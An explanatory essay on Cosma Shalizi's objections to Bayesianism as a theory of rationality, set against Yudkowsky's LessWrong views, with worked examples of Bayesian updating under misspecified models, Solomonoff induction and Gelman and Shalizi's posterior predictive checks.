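# Cosma Shalizi's critiques of Bayesianism and what they mean for rationalist epistemology

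## Shalizi, Bayesian updating and the LessWrong ideal of rationality

Cosma Shalizi is a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who writes the blog Three-Toed Sloth. For more than two decades he has criticised Bayesianism, the doctrine that a rational person believes things to varying degrees, that these degrees obey the laws of probability, and that evidence should change them by a single rule, Bayes's theorem. Many philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers hold some version of it. So do many members of LessWrong, a web forum on human rationality that the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members call themselves rationalists.

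Shalizi received his doctorate in physics in 2001 and joined Carnegie Mellon in 2005, according to his university biography. He is a frequentist, which means he judges a statistical method by how often it would give the right answer over repeated draws of the data. He also works on Bayesian methods. His faculty page, *Cosma Shalizi*, calls Bayesian inference "a smoothing or regularization device", meaning a way to keep an estimate from varying too much with the data. His online notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures*, which he began in 2008 and was still revising in April 2026, collects results on when such methods converge on the truth, including his own 2009 paper on updating when every hypothesis is wrong. He objects to Bayesianism as a philosophy. In *Praxis and Ideology in Bayesian Data Analysis*, a June 2010 blog post, he complained of "the presentation of Bayesianism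 as the sum total of rationality". He files his posts on the subject under *Bayes, anti-Bayes*, which he describes as a "hobby-horse".

### Bayes's theorem and its vocabulary

Suppose that 1% of the people who come for screening have a certain disease. The test detects 90% of the cases, and it also gives a false alarm for 9% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of those test positive; 990 are well, and about 89 of those test positive too. A positive result therefore leaves a person with 9 chances in 98 of being ill, or about 9%. Bayes's theorem puts the same calculation in general form:

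p(A|B) = p(B|A) × p(A) / p(B)

Here A is the illness, B is the positive result, and p(A|B) means the probability of A given B. The prior, p(A), is the starting probability of 1%. The likelihood, p(B|A), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, here 90%. The formula gives the posterior, p(A|B), and Bayesian updating means replacing the prior with the posterior whenever data arrive.

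The procedure is the same with several hypotheses. In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky (2005) imagines a shopper who notes the last two digits of the price of walnuts each week and considers three theories: the price always ends in 51, it ends somewhere in the fifties, or it could end in anything. The shopper starts with odds of 1 to 10 to 200, multiplies each number by the probability its theory gave to the observed digits, and rescales the results to total 100%.

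| Theory | Probability it gives to 51 | Prior | After one 51 | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 51 (with a little slack) | 90% | 0.5% | 24% | 89% |
| Somewhere in the fifties | 9% | 4.7% | 24% | 9% |
| Anything from 0 to 99 | 1% | 94.8% | 53% | 2% |
| *Predictive probability of 51 next time* | | *1.8%* | *24%* | *81%* |

The bottom row averages the three theories' forecasts, weighting each forecast by its theory's current probability. Statisticians call the full set of such averages, one for every possible price, the predictive distribution. It can forecast prices well even while the shopper is unsure which theory is right.

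Everything in the table depends on the list of theories. If the shop in fact alternates between 51 and 23, and that theory isn't on the list, the shopper will never reach it, however many visits they make, because a prior of zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The support of a prior is, roughly, the set of hypotheses it does not rule out.

Everyone in this dispute accepts Bayes's theorem, but they disagree about what the probabilities in it are. In the screening example, every number is a frequency, the share of some group of people. *We Have Ways of Making You Talk* (Shalizi, 1998) uses a harder case, in which A is the claim that the spoon-bender Uri Geller is psychic and B is the bending of a spoon without physical force. Because there is no population of Gellers of whom some percentage are psychic, A can be given a probability only if probability means a degree of belief. Shalizi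 grants that, with this meaning, it is hard to avoid treating Bayes's theorem as the rule for how far evidence supports a claim.

### The rationalist position

Yudkowsky takes that step gladly, and much of *A Technical Explanation* is about how to score degrees of belief against what happens. He compares probability to a lump of clay that a forecaster spreads over the possible outcomes, so putting more on one leaves less for the others. Suppose she gave 60% to a green light on the first flash and, if green came first, 25% to a blue light on the second, and both happened. She thereby gave 15% to the pair. Yudkowsky requires the total score to be the same whether the pair counts as one prediction or two, so that Score(0.15) = Score(0.60) + Score(0.25), and only a logarithm does that. The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, since a person who thinks an event is 60% likely expects to score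 best by reporting 60%.

A good score requires more than calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who answers "50%" to ten yes-or-no questions is perfectly calibrated but has given the true set of answers a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Someone who says "90%" each time and gets two wrong is overconfident but has given the true set a higher probability, about 1 in 230.

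For Yudkowsky, "98% sure" has to mean being wrong about twice in a hundred similar questions. A frequentist can check that, so the Bayesian and frequentist meanings of probability are closer than the quarrel suggests. Yudkowsky adds that someone who starts with well-calibrated priors and updates by Bayes' theorem will end with well-calibrated conclusions. However, the theorem cannot supply calibration that the priors lack.

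Yudkowsky's *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), one of the essays known as the Sequences that became LessWrong's founding texts, makes the more ambitious claim that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian". The argument borrows from physics. Suppose a mind at first has no mutual information with some part of the world, meaning that an observer could learn nothing about that part from the mind's state, and later has ten bits. Yudkowsky argues that the mind must have met evidence and shifted, at least sometimes, in the direction that Bayes's theorem prescribes. Otherwise the information came from nothing, which he likens to a wheel that spins for ever without a power source. *Rationalization is Superior to Rationality*, a LessWrong post that sets Yudkowsky's views beside Shalizi's, quotes him defining rationality in a similar spirit, as starting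 from evidence and calculating through to a probable conclusion.

Even if one accepts the physics, the argument shows only that whatever finds truth has some Bayesian structure. Something with that structure can still fail to find truth, as the shopper with the wrong list of theories does. A frequentist's significance test also counts as Bayesian in this sense if it works, so the argument gives no reason to prefer explicit updating to the test. Yudkowsky expected readers to point to useful non-Bayesian methods, and his answer relies on a distinction between tools and laws that he later developed at more length.

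Richard Ngo's *Against Strong Bayesianism* (2020) takes the terms "weak" and "strong" Bayesianism from an earlier writer. Weak Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian updating defines ideal rationality, so that science and ordinary thinking succeed to the extent that they approximate it. Ngo quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the failures and successes of any approximation "will be explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory". Shalizi criticizes the strong view. He could accept much of the weak view, though he might object to "very often".

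Yudkowsky warns in *A Technical Explanation* that its reasoning is not the consensus of Bayesian researchers, adding, "At least, not yet."

### Severe tests

Shalizi had set out an alternative years before these essays. The 1998 piece with the Geller example, a long review of *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) by the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, contains his earliest extended statement on the subject.

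The review begins with a problem for Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting conjectures. If someone claims that a slot machine pays out 99% of the time, and it pays only twice in 10,000 plays, any sensible person would reject the claim. But the result does not strictly contradict the claim, because two payouts remain possible. Popper could say only that scientists must make a risky decision about when to reject.

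Mayo's answer draws on the theory of testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s, in which the quality of a test depends on how often it leads its users into error. She calls a test severe if it has "an overwhelmingly good chance of revealing the presence of a specific error" when the error exists, and will not indicate the error when it doesn't. When a hypothesis passes, the severity of the pass is the probability that the test would have produced a worse fit than the one observed if the hypothesis were false.

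For example, the hypothesis might be that a coin lands heads less than 70% of the time, with more heads counting as a worse fit. Ten flips give five heads. If the coin did land heads 70% of the time, ten flips would give more than five heads about 85% of the time, so the hypothesis passes with a severity of 0.85 against that error. Fifty heads in a hundred flips would raise the severity above 0.999. Severity measures how reliably the test catches a certain kind of mistake, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

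Shalizi sides with Mayo against the Bayesians for several reasons. He argues that a hypothesis is either true or false, and that giving it a probability would make sense only if, in a phrase he takes from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, "universes were as plenty as blackberries" and one could draw a sample of them from a bag. He also has a more technical objection to p(B), the denominator in Bayes's formula, which requires adding up the probability of the evidence under every possibility. This is easy when the only possibilities are that a patient is ill or well, but in science they include theories that nobody has thought of. Shalizi calls the probability of an experimental result if all known hypotheses are wrong a "perfectly ridiculous" quantity.

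Bayesians can prove that, under suitable conditions, people who start from different priors converge as evidence accumulates. Mayo replies that, for any fixed body of evidence, two scientists can still end up as far apart as one likes if their priors differ enough, even if neither prior is 0 or 1. For example, if the evidence is a thousand times more probable when a theory is true than when it is false, a scientist who starts at even odds ends up 99.9% confident in the theory, and one who starts at one in a million ends up 0.1% confident. Real scientists often agree quickly about what a result shows, and Shalizi thinks the Bayesian account fits this poorly. A Bayesian can answer that real scientists seldom start so far apart, but then their agreement is due to their training, and the theorem does little to explain it.

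The rationalist counter-charge, which Yudkowsky makes in *A Technical Explanation*, is that statisticians who look only at likelihoods will always overfit. After ten coin flips, the hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to give exactly that sequence has about a thousand times the likelihood of the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Bayesians avoid favoring the first hypothesis by giving it a low prior, since the prior for a fixed coin must be divided among all the sequences someone might have fixed. Mayo's definition, read naively, has the same problem, because a fair coin would have matched the sequence less well 1,023 times in 1,024. Error statisticians can avoid it by counting the choice of hypothesis as part of the test. A procedure that picks its sequence after seeing the flips finds a perfect match every time, whatever the coin is like, so it has no power to detect error.

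Shalizi admired the book but had two doubts. He was unsure that severe tests could justify inferences from experimental outcomes to what lies behind them, such as from the success of quantum mechanics to the reality of wave functions. He also pointed out that Galileo had reliable experimental knowledge about two centuries before anyone had a theory of error. If Galileo tested severely without statistics, he must have judged severity by something like intuition, and Shalizi wanted to know what that intuition was and why people have it. Shalizi left this question open in his review, but Yudkowsky offers an answer in his essays, which is that informal good judgement is Bayesian underneath.

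### Overcoming bias and super-intelligences

Shalizi's tone was sharper by June 2010, when he announced in a post a paper he had written with the Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman on what data analysts do in practice. In passing, he blamed Bayesian ideology for two errors: the idea that using a prior is a way of "overcoming bias", and "myths about Bayesian super-intelligences".

The first is partly a joke about the technical term "bias". In statistics, bias is the gap between the average of an estimate over repeated samples and the true value, and a prior normally adds some. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and an analyst flips it ten times. The proportion of heads is right on average, with a variance of 0.021. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible probability of heads as equally likely will estimate (heads + 1)/12, which averages 0.667. The prior biases this estimate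 downward but also reduces its variance to 0.015, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.016.

On LessWrong, "bias" means the predictable errors of human judgement, such as overconfidence, so the joke has less force there. An enthusiast who starts from the failure rate of earlier ventures will probably judge a new one better. But the prior helps in that case because it is accurate. Expressing a prejudice as a number does not make it less of a prejudice, and the 1998 review had already described Bayesians as condensing their prejudices into numbers between 0 and 1.

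The post mentions neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong. It may be a reply to him, since Overcoming Bias was also the name of the blog where he published the Sequences before LessWrong existed, but the wording alone does not establish that he was the target.

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a claim of the second kind. It says that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple. One bit of data can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, so a theory that starts at one in 2^1000 needs something like a thousand well-chosen bits to become a serious candidate, and a video frame can hold many more than that. Yudkowsky concedes that a bit helps only if it is correlated with the question. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical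 scheme that covers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all at once with unlimited computing power.

On those terms, the list of hypotheses includes the truth from the start, provided that some program can express it. In a footnote to his post, Shalizi observes that economists who analyse data will allow that the truth may lie outside the support of their prior, whereas "Real Bayesians" enlarge the prior until it covers everything that might be true. An economist with three models of inflation and forty years of figures cannot enlarge the prior that way, and all three models may be false.

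## Theorems and constructed examples: updating when every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose the economist updates the three models on the forty years of figures. Statisticians call this set of models misspecified because none of them is the true source of the data. Bayes's theorem still works as usual, and the three posterior probabilities add up to 100%. With enough data, one false model normally ends up with almost all the probability. How bad this is depends on which model it is and how well it predicts.

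### Certainty in advance

Shalizi complains in *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009) that a surprisingly large number of people are satisfied with a theorem that the probabilist Joseph Doob published in 1949. The theorem has two main conditions. The truth must lie in the support of the prior, and some estimation method must be consistent, meaning that it converges on the truth as data accumulate. The agent's posterior will then concentrate on the truth, except on a set of data sequences with prior probability zero.

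That probability is the agent's own, so the theorem proves only that the agent is certain in advance that it will converge. For example, a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads gives zero probability to each individual value, including 0.6. Doob's theorem therefore allows an agent with this prior to fail every time the true value is 0.6. (The agent does succeed, but proving that takes a different theorem.) An agent is just as certain when its prior rules out the truth. Gelman and Shalizi (2011) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that such an agent still thinks Doob's theorem applies.

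The second condition bothers Shalizi too. Every proof of Bayesian consistency he knows of requires some non-Bayesian method to be consistent as well. In *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* he asks whether Bayesian methods ever converge when nothing else does, and recalls that the philosopher John Earman said no. This makes Bayesian methods one of several ways to reach the truth, but it is no reason to distrust them.

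In 1986 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that the gap in Doob's theorem is real. If the prior is badly suited to the source of the data, the posterior can converge on the wrong model even when the observations are independent draws from a single well-behaved distribution. Their examples need a very large space of hypotheses. But they later showed that when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior closes in on the observed frequencies exponentially fast if the prior puts some minimum weight near every possible distribution.

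Shalizi ran into this difficulty in 2003, when his first attempt at a convergence proof implied that updating is always consistent. He had overlooked hypotheses that predict very badly in the long run but fit well for a long time. His example is a model that has memorised the first 13,127 observations and repeats them forever. It fits perfectly until the data stop matching the repeated sequence, but by then another model, which has memorised the first 26,254 observations, still fits.

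After 100 flips of a fair coin, such a model gives the data a probability of 1, while the correct hypothesis gives them 1 in 2^100. The memoriser then has a higher posterior probability unless its prior was less than 1/2^100 of the correct hypothesis's. Yudkowsky's way of dividing up the prior for a fixed coin imposes roughly this penalty. Shalizi's remedy similarly requires a limit on how much weight memorisers get, but he would not set their prior to zero, since a sequence might really repeat for ever.

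### Convergence on the least bad hypothesis

Robert Berk had worked out in 1966 what happens to the posterior under misspecification when the observations are independent draws. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended the analysis to data with complicated dependence over time, such as economic series. The result relies on relative entropy, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. If q is the true distribution of the data and p(·|θ) is the distribution under hypothesis θ, the relative entropy rate is

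d(θ) = lim (1/n) E[ log ( q(y₁, …, yₙ) / p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) ) ] as n grows,

where E means the average over data from the true source. This is the amount of logarithmic score that a forecaster loses per observation, in the long run, by believing θ instead of the truth. (The 2011 text of Gelman and Shalizi prints the fraction upside down, which would make d negative.) If d* is the lowest value of d in the support of the prior, then

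posterior weight of θ ≈ prior weight of θ × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*)).

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the agent considers only the hypotheses 50% and 80%. Their relative entropies from the true distribution are 0.020 and 0.105. After 100 flips, the 80% hypothesis typically has about 1/4,700 of the weight of the 50% hypothesis, and after 200 flips about 1/22,000,000. The agent becomes certain that the coin is fair, which is false but closer to the truth than the 80% hypothesis.

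The theorem assumes that each hypothesis has a relative entropy rate and that its average log-likelihood converges to the value this rate implies, so that past performance is a guide to future performance. The prior must also give some weight to hypotheses with a finite rate. The other assumptions deal with slow starters like the memorisers. They require a set of well-behaved hypotheses that can be enlarged slowly, so that the likelihoods inside it converge in time and it comes to include hypotheses close to the best available. As the set grows, the prior weight outside it must shrink exponentially, at a rate above 2d*.

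This last requirement is awkward because the agent doesn't know d*, which measures how wrong the best available hypothesis is. A prior can satisfy the assumptions for one source of data and violate them for another. Shalizi concludes that, at least with his techniques, no condition on the prior alone can guarantee convergence when the model is misspecified.

He presents the theorem partly as good news, since it helps explain why Bayesian methods so often work in practice. But the hypothesis with the lowest relative entropy may still have the wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about. Berk also showed that if two hypotheses tie for the lowest, the posterior can alternate between them forever.

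In *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) consider an agent who thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 25% or 75%. The odds in favour of 75% are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. If heads and tails strictly alternate, starting with heads, the odds switch between 3 to 1 and even forever. If the coin is fair and the flips are random, a lead of 10 for heads or tails is ordinary after 100 flips, and it gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 for a false hypothesis.

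### Two finger puzzles

Shalizi cut two examples of this kind from the 2009 paper and published them on his blog as *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009). In both, each observation is drawn independently, with equal probability, from one of two normal distributions. One has mean −1, the other has mean 1, and both have variance 1. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 2.

The agent in the first example considers only two hypotheses, that all the data come from N(1,1) or that they all come from N(−1,1), and gives each a prior of 50%. Each observation x multiplies the odds in favour of N(1,1) by e^(2x), so after n observations the odds are e^(2z), where z is the sum of the data. Since z is a random walk with variance 2n, it tends to move further from zero as n grows.

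| Observations | Standard deviation of z | Odds when z is that large | Chance that the agent is over 99% sure of one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | about 7,700 to 1 | 61% |
| 100 | 14 | about 2 × 10^12 to 1 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 141 | about 10^123 to 1 | 99% |

The walk always crosses zero again eventually, so the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. Meanwhile, the sample mean converges to 0, the correct answer.

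Shalizi is amused that the agent goes so wrong "while starting from the right answer", because its forecast for the first observation is exactly the true distribution. This is a little unfair to the agent's inference, since the prior matches the truth for one observation but not for a sequence. In the agent's model, a single coin flip at the start fixes the mean for good, so any two observations have a correlation of one half, whereas the true correlation is zero. If the agent had included a hypothesis on which the mean is drawn afresh each time, the odds in favour of that hypothesis after 100 observations would typically exceed 10^20 to 1.

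The mistake is therefore in the list of hypotheses, as it was for the shopper who had not thought of alternating prices, and the agent cannot discover this by updating. A longer list does not necessarily help. Shalizi sets an exercise in which the prior covers every possible mean except those between −1 and 1, and the posterior density goes to zero everywhere except at the two edges of the gap.

In the second example, the agent allows for any mean, with a normal prior centred on 0, but assumes that the variance around the mean is 1. If the prior also has variance 1, then after n observations the posterior for the mean is normal, centred on n/(n+1) times the sample mean, with variance 1/(n+1). The agent therefore learns, correctly, that the mean is 0. Its forecast for the next observation starts with the correct variance, 2, but that variance falls towards 1 as data accumulate. Shalizi describes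 the agent as certain that the data "any time now will start settling down". The agent ends up expecting values beyond ±3 about 0.3% of the time, but they occur 2.3% of the time.

The agent did assume the variance of 1 rather than infer it, but every parametric model relies on some such assumption, and no amount of data will make this agent revise its own.

### Good forecasts from a posterior that never settles

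Misspecification can also be nearly harmless. The main example in the 2009 paper is the "even process", a two-state machine of a kind mathematicians call sofic. In state 2, it is equally likely to print a 0 and stay there or to print a 1 and move to state 1. In state 1, it always prints a 1 and returns to state 2. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length, separated by 0s.

The agent tries to learn this process with Markov chains of every finite order, which are models that predict the next symbol from the last k symbols, for some fixed k. None of them is right, because when the last k symbols are all 1s, the next symbol depends on whether the whole block so far has an odd or even length, which can't be determined from those k symbols alone. A higher order always gives a better approximation, so d* is 0, but no hypothesis reaches it. The posterior keeps moving to higher orders, yet the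 predictive distribution converges on the true one.

However, the agent will always conclude that the sequence 010 can occur, because Shalizi allowed only chains in which every transition has positive probability. He notes that non-Bayesian methods get this question right, one of them by reconstructing the hidden states. A Bayesian who put two-state machines into the prior could presumably learn the answer as well. The example is better evidence that good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation than that Bayesians are worse at explanation.

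Averaging has a further benefit when all the models are wrong. The squared error of the average forecast equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If the truth is 52 and two models say 40 and 60, their squared errors are 144 and 64, which average 104. The variance of the forecasts is 100, and the combined forecast of 50 has a squared error of 4. It is therefore useful to keep several models that make different mistakes, but updating tends to eliminate all but one.

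### Bayes's rule as natural selection

The 2009 proof grew out of an analogy with evolution that turned out to be an identity. Biologists describe natural selection in a large population with the replicator equation:

new share of a type = old share × fitness of the type / average fitness.

This is Bayes's theorem if we read "type" as "hypothesis", "share" as "probability" and "fitness" as "likelihood". In the walnut example, the theory "always 51" had about 3.75 times the average fitness when the second 51 arrived, so its share grew by that factor.

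This complicates Yudkowsky's claim that whatever finds truth must be at least vaguely Bayesian. Bayesian updating is a simple case of the replicator equation, one where a type's fitness does not depend on how common the other types are. The same equation describes some kinds of reinforcement learning, or habit formation, so one could just as well say that all successful thinking is vaguely Darwinian. A defender of Yudkowsky might answer that the likelihood is special because selecting for it ties survival to truth. But Shalizi observes that nearly all his theorems would hold for other measures of predictive loss, provided the average loss converges.

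The comparison also shows that updating doesn't produce new hypotheses. Darwin and Wallace's theory had two parts, variation and selection, and Bayes's rule supplies only selection.

### Leaving room for the unknown

The most natural reply is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". In a LessWrong discussion of Gelman and Shalizi's paper, *Non-Bayesianism for Bayesians*, one commenter calls giving an unlisted hypothesis zero probability "an outright bug" and says that a sane agent with limited resources would include "something else" on its list.

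This works very well for the finger puzzles. Suppose "something else" means a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and the agent in the first example gives it a prior of one in a million. Its posterior will typically exceed that of each original hypothesis within about fifty observations. But this hypothesis makes a definite forecast, which a true catch-all does not. The catch-all's posterior depends on the probability of the data under it, a quantity Shalizi called ridiculous in 1998. Say the known theories have a combined prior of 99%, and the data have a probability of one in a million under each. If their probability under the catch-all is one in ten thousand, its posterior is about 50%. If it is one in a hundred million, the posterior is 0.01%.

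Arguing that unknown theories are too improbable to matter does not solve this problem. The philosophers Fitelson and Thomason (2008) argue in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* that ignoring them is safe only under special conditions, such as being certain that no unknown theory explains the phenomenon. Gelman and Shalizi cite them to support the claim that including a catch-all generally changes the posterior a great deal. In practice, a catch-all can be useful as a signal that the agent should look for a new theory, though it doesn't identify one.

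### Solomonoff's universal prior

A bolder reply is to include every hypothesis from the start, which is what Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's ideal, is meant to do. It gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it.

The main guarantee of Solomonoff induction follows from a simple inequality. A weighted average of hypotheses gives any data at least the probability w × p, where w is one hypothesis's prior weight and p is the probability that hypothesis gives the data. On the logarithmic score, the average therefore never falls more than log₂(1/w) bits behind that hypothesis, however long the data run. For Solomonoff's prior, this limit is about K bits, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff, who invented the scheme, proved a related bound for binary data from a computable source.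 The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most about 0.35K. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 350. Because the total is finite, the forecasts must become accurate.

But no computer can carry out the calculation, since it would have to know what every possible program will eventually print. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and a bad choice can make the bound too large to be useful. If the true source lies outside the class, the predictions need not converge on the truth. The inequality still holds, but it compares the agent only with hypotheses in the class. For example, the agent in the first finger puzzle is never more than one bit behind the better of its two hypotheses, but it falls behind the truth by almost one bit per observation.

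A prior may also be unable to express everything that people mean by preferring simplicity. In *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?*, Belot shows that some simplicity-driven ways of fitting curves to data do not correspond to any prior.

### Changing the rule

The statistician Peter Grünwald and his colleagues propose changing the updating itself. They raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior, so that the agent learns more slowly. They recommend this when ordinary updating is inconsistent. It would not help much with the first finger puzzle, because with a power of one half, the odds after 100 observations would still be around a million to one, instead of 10^12 to 1, and would keep growing.

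Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, confirm that tempered updating generally has the same long-run limit as Bayes's rule. They also study a different kind of cautious agent, who moves only a fraction of the way from the old belief to the Bayesian posterior, a fraction that shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n. They prove that, with finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, this agent's forecasts converge on the best possible mixture of the hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 25% or that it is 75%. A Bayesian ends up forecasting 75%, while the cautious agent ends up giving the hypotheses weights of one-sixth and five-sixths, for a forecast of two-thirds.

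Caution can also keep an agent from becoming certain of the truth. In another of their examples, an agent is trying to learn which of two states the world is in, and a certain signal appears two-thirds of the time in the true state. If the agent wrongly thinks that the signal appears 90% of the time in that state and 10% in the other, a Bayesian becomes certain of the truth, while the cautious agent gets stuck at 71%. If the two figures are reversed, the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the cautious agent still gives the true one a probability of 7/24, or 29%. The cautious agent's conclusions, unlike a Bayesian's, can also depend on whether the data arrive one at a time or all at once.

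A strong Bayesian can fairly reply that the new rule is an easy way to imitate a better prior. Bervoets and colleagues themselves note that their agent learns what a Bayesian would learn if the list included every mixture of the original hypotheses. But a Bayesian who gives this reply concedes that an agent limited to the original list may do better by not updating as a Bayesian.

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, members of the rationalist community, proposed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose world is too complicated to appear on their own list of hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case over the set. A hypothesis can then specify part of the world, such as every second digit of a sequence, and leave the rest open.

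### From toy agents to real ones

After hearing from readers of the finger puzzles, Shalizi added a note saying that actual Bayesian statisticians are not "this dumb". They would run a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, and notice that the two look nothing alike. But he added that such a check lies "completely outside the formal apparatus of Bayesian inference".

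The toy agents fail because they can do nothing except update. One such counterexample is enough to refute the claim that updating will correct any mistake given sufficient data. But the examples are not evidence about how often real priors are that bad, because Shalizi chose these priors to make a point. The theorems are also mostly about the limit of infinite data, while the economist has only forty years of figures.

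Yudkowsky can reply that the ideal reasoner has the true hypothesis on its list, so these are failures of imperfect tools, not of the law. But a person whose list is incomplete needs to know when to distrust it and how to extend it, and the law gives no rule for either. Working statisticians face this problem every day, and we can look at how they handle it.

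## Evidence from statistical practice: the Gelman-Shalizi paper and its critics

Gelman teaches statistics and political science at Columbia University. In a blog post, *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, he recalls that he had wanted to write about the philosophy behind his methods for almost twenty years. He asked Shalizi to join him because Shalizi knew the philosophy of science written since 1970. A couple of statistics journals turned their paper down before a psychology journal published it in 2013, with five commentaries.

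Gelman and Shalizi attack what they call "the usual story", in which a scientist lists the rival theories, gives each a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as data come in. They think that good Bayesian statisticians hardly ever learn this way. Instead, these statisticians build a model, derive its consequences, look for where it fails to fit the data, and then replace or enlarge it. They use Bayes's theorem within the model to estimate its unknown quantities.

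In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose work they cannot fully supervise. Gelman and Shalizi apply the term to a scientist and her software. The software acts as a Bayesian agent, which is certain that one hypothesis on its list is exactly true and can learn only by updating. The scientist doesn't share this certainty. In social science, she is usually sure that every model on the list is false and hopes only that one is close enough for her purpose. She therefore has to check the agent's work from outside. Gelman and Shalizi say that Bayesian philosophy implies thinking like the agent, but they don't claim that actual Bayesians think this way.

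### Two studies of American politics

Gelman and his colleagues wanted to know how income affects voting in each of the fifty states. They began with survey data and the model

Pr(Republican vote) = logit⁻¹(a + bx),

where x is the voter's income on a scale from −2 to 2, a differs from state to state, and b is the same everywhere. (The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability.) If b were 0.3, for example, an evenly divided state would go from 35% Republican in the lowest income group to 65% in the highest, and so would every other evenly divided state.

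Gelman and his colleagues plotted the fitted curves against the survey averages for each state and found that they did not match. They then let the effect of income vary by state as well, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model failed too, especially when they tried to estimate the votes of separate ethnic groups, so they allowed curves that bend or change direction. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

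The older example is a study of legislative redistricting that Gelman published with Gary King in 1994. They measured how much each state's electoral map favoured one party in two successive elections, and compared states that had redrawn their districts in between with states that had not. The standard method is to fit two parallel lines, one for each group, and treat the gap between them as the effect of redistricting. A graph showed that the lines were not parallel. The old bias predicted the new one well where the districts had stayed the same, but much less well where legislators had redrawn them. The main effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party it had favoured.

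Parallel lines can easily hide such an effect. Suppose a bias of 10 points normally shrinks to 9, but to 3 after redistricting. Redistricting then takes 6 points from whichever party the state favoured. If equally many states favoured each party, the average effect on each party is zero.

Gelman picked both cases from his own research and judged their success himself. They show that a Bayesian can make discoveries without ever comparing the probabilities of models, which is enough to answer people who cite the success of Bayesian statistics as support for the usual story, but they don't show how common the practice is. Gelman and Shalizi call their philosophy a minority view, and they have more than once met Bayesians who refused to test their models because they considered the models subjective. At least one other user of Bayesian methods shares Gelman and Shalizi's attitude. Borsboom (2025),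 in *In defense of frequentism*, describes himself as a regular "practical Bayesian" and then explains why he is not a Bayesian.

Nobody analysed the same data by updating alone for comparison. A Bayesian who had allowed for different slopes from the start would have found them that way. A strong Bayesian can also argue that a description of how statisticians work cannot refute an ideal of how they should work.

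### Checking a model against its own simulations

Gelman and Shalizi recommend the posterior predictive check, an idea they trace to work by George Box and Donald Rubin in the early 1980s. If y is the real data, θ stands for the model's parameters and y* is a simulated data set of the same size, then

p(y*|y) = ∫ p(y*|θ) p(θ|y) dθ.

The analyst draws a value of θ from the posterior, simulates a data set y* from it, and repeats this a few thousand times. She then compares the simulations with the real data y, preferably on a graph. If she wants a number, she chooses some feature T of the data and estimates Pr(T(y*) > T(y) | y) as the share of simulations in which T is larger than in the real data.

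The check works well on the finger puzzle in which the agent assumed a variance of 1 and the true variance was 2. With 1,000 observations, the sample variances of the simulated data lie near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The real sample variance is near 2, more than twenty standard deviations away.

The result of the check depends heavily on the choice of T. An analyst who compared means would find nothing wrong, because the agent estimated the mean from the same data. Passing that check is no evidence for the model, since the model would pass with almost any variance. Some statisticians therefore complain that posterior predictive checks have too little power to detect errors.

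Suppose the analyst checks the variance, sees that the model fails, and makes the variance a free parameter. The new model will converge to a single normal distribution with a variance of 2. It passes the variance check but is still wrong, because the data come from two overlapping distributions. She could detect this by checking the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, but only if she thought to do so. The simulated values would lie near 3, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the real one near 2.5.

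The agent in the puzzle can do the first of these calculations. Under its own model, the probability of a sample variance of 2 or more is less than 1 in 10^60, but updating doesn't use that number. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, concluded that tests of this kind "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". In his view, someone willing to consider other models should add them to the list and update.

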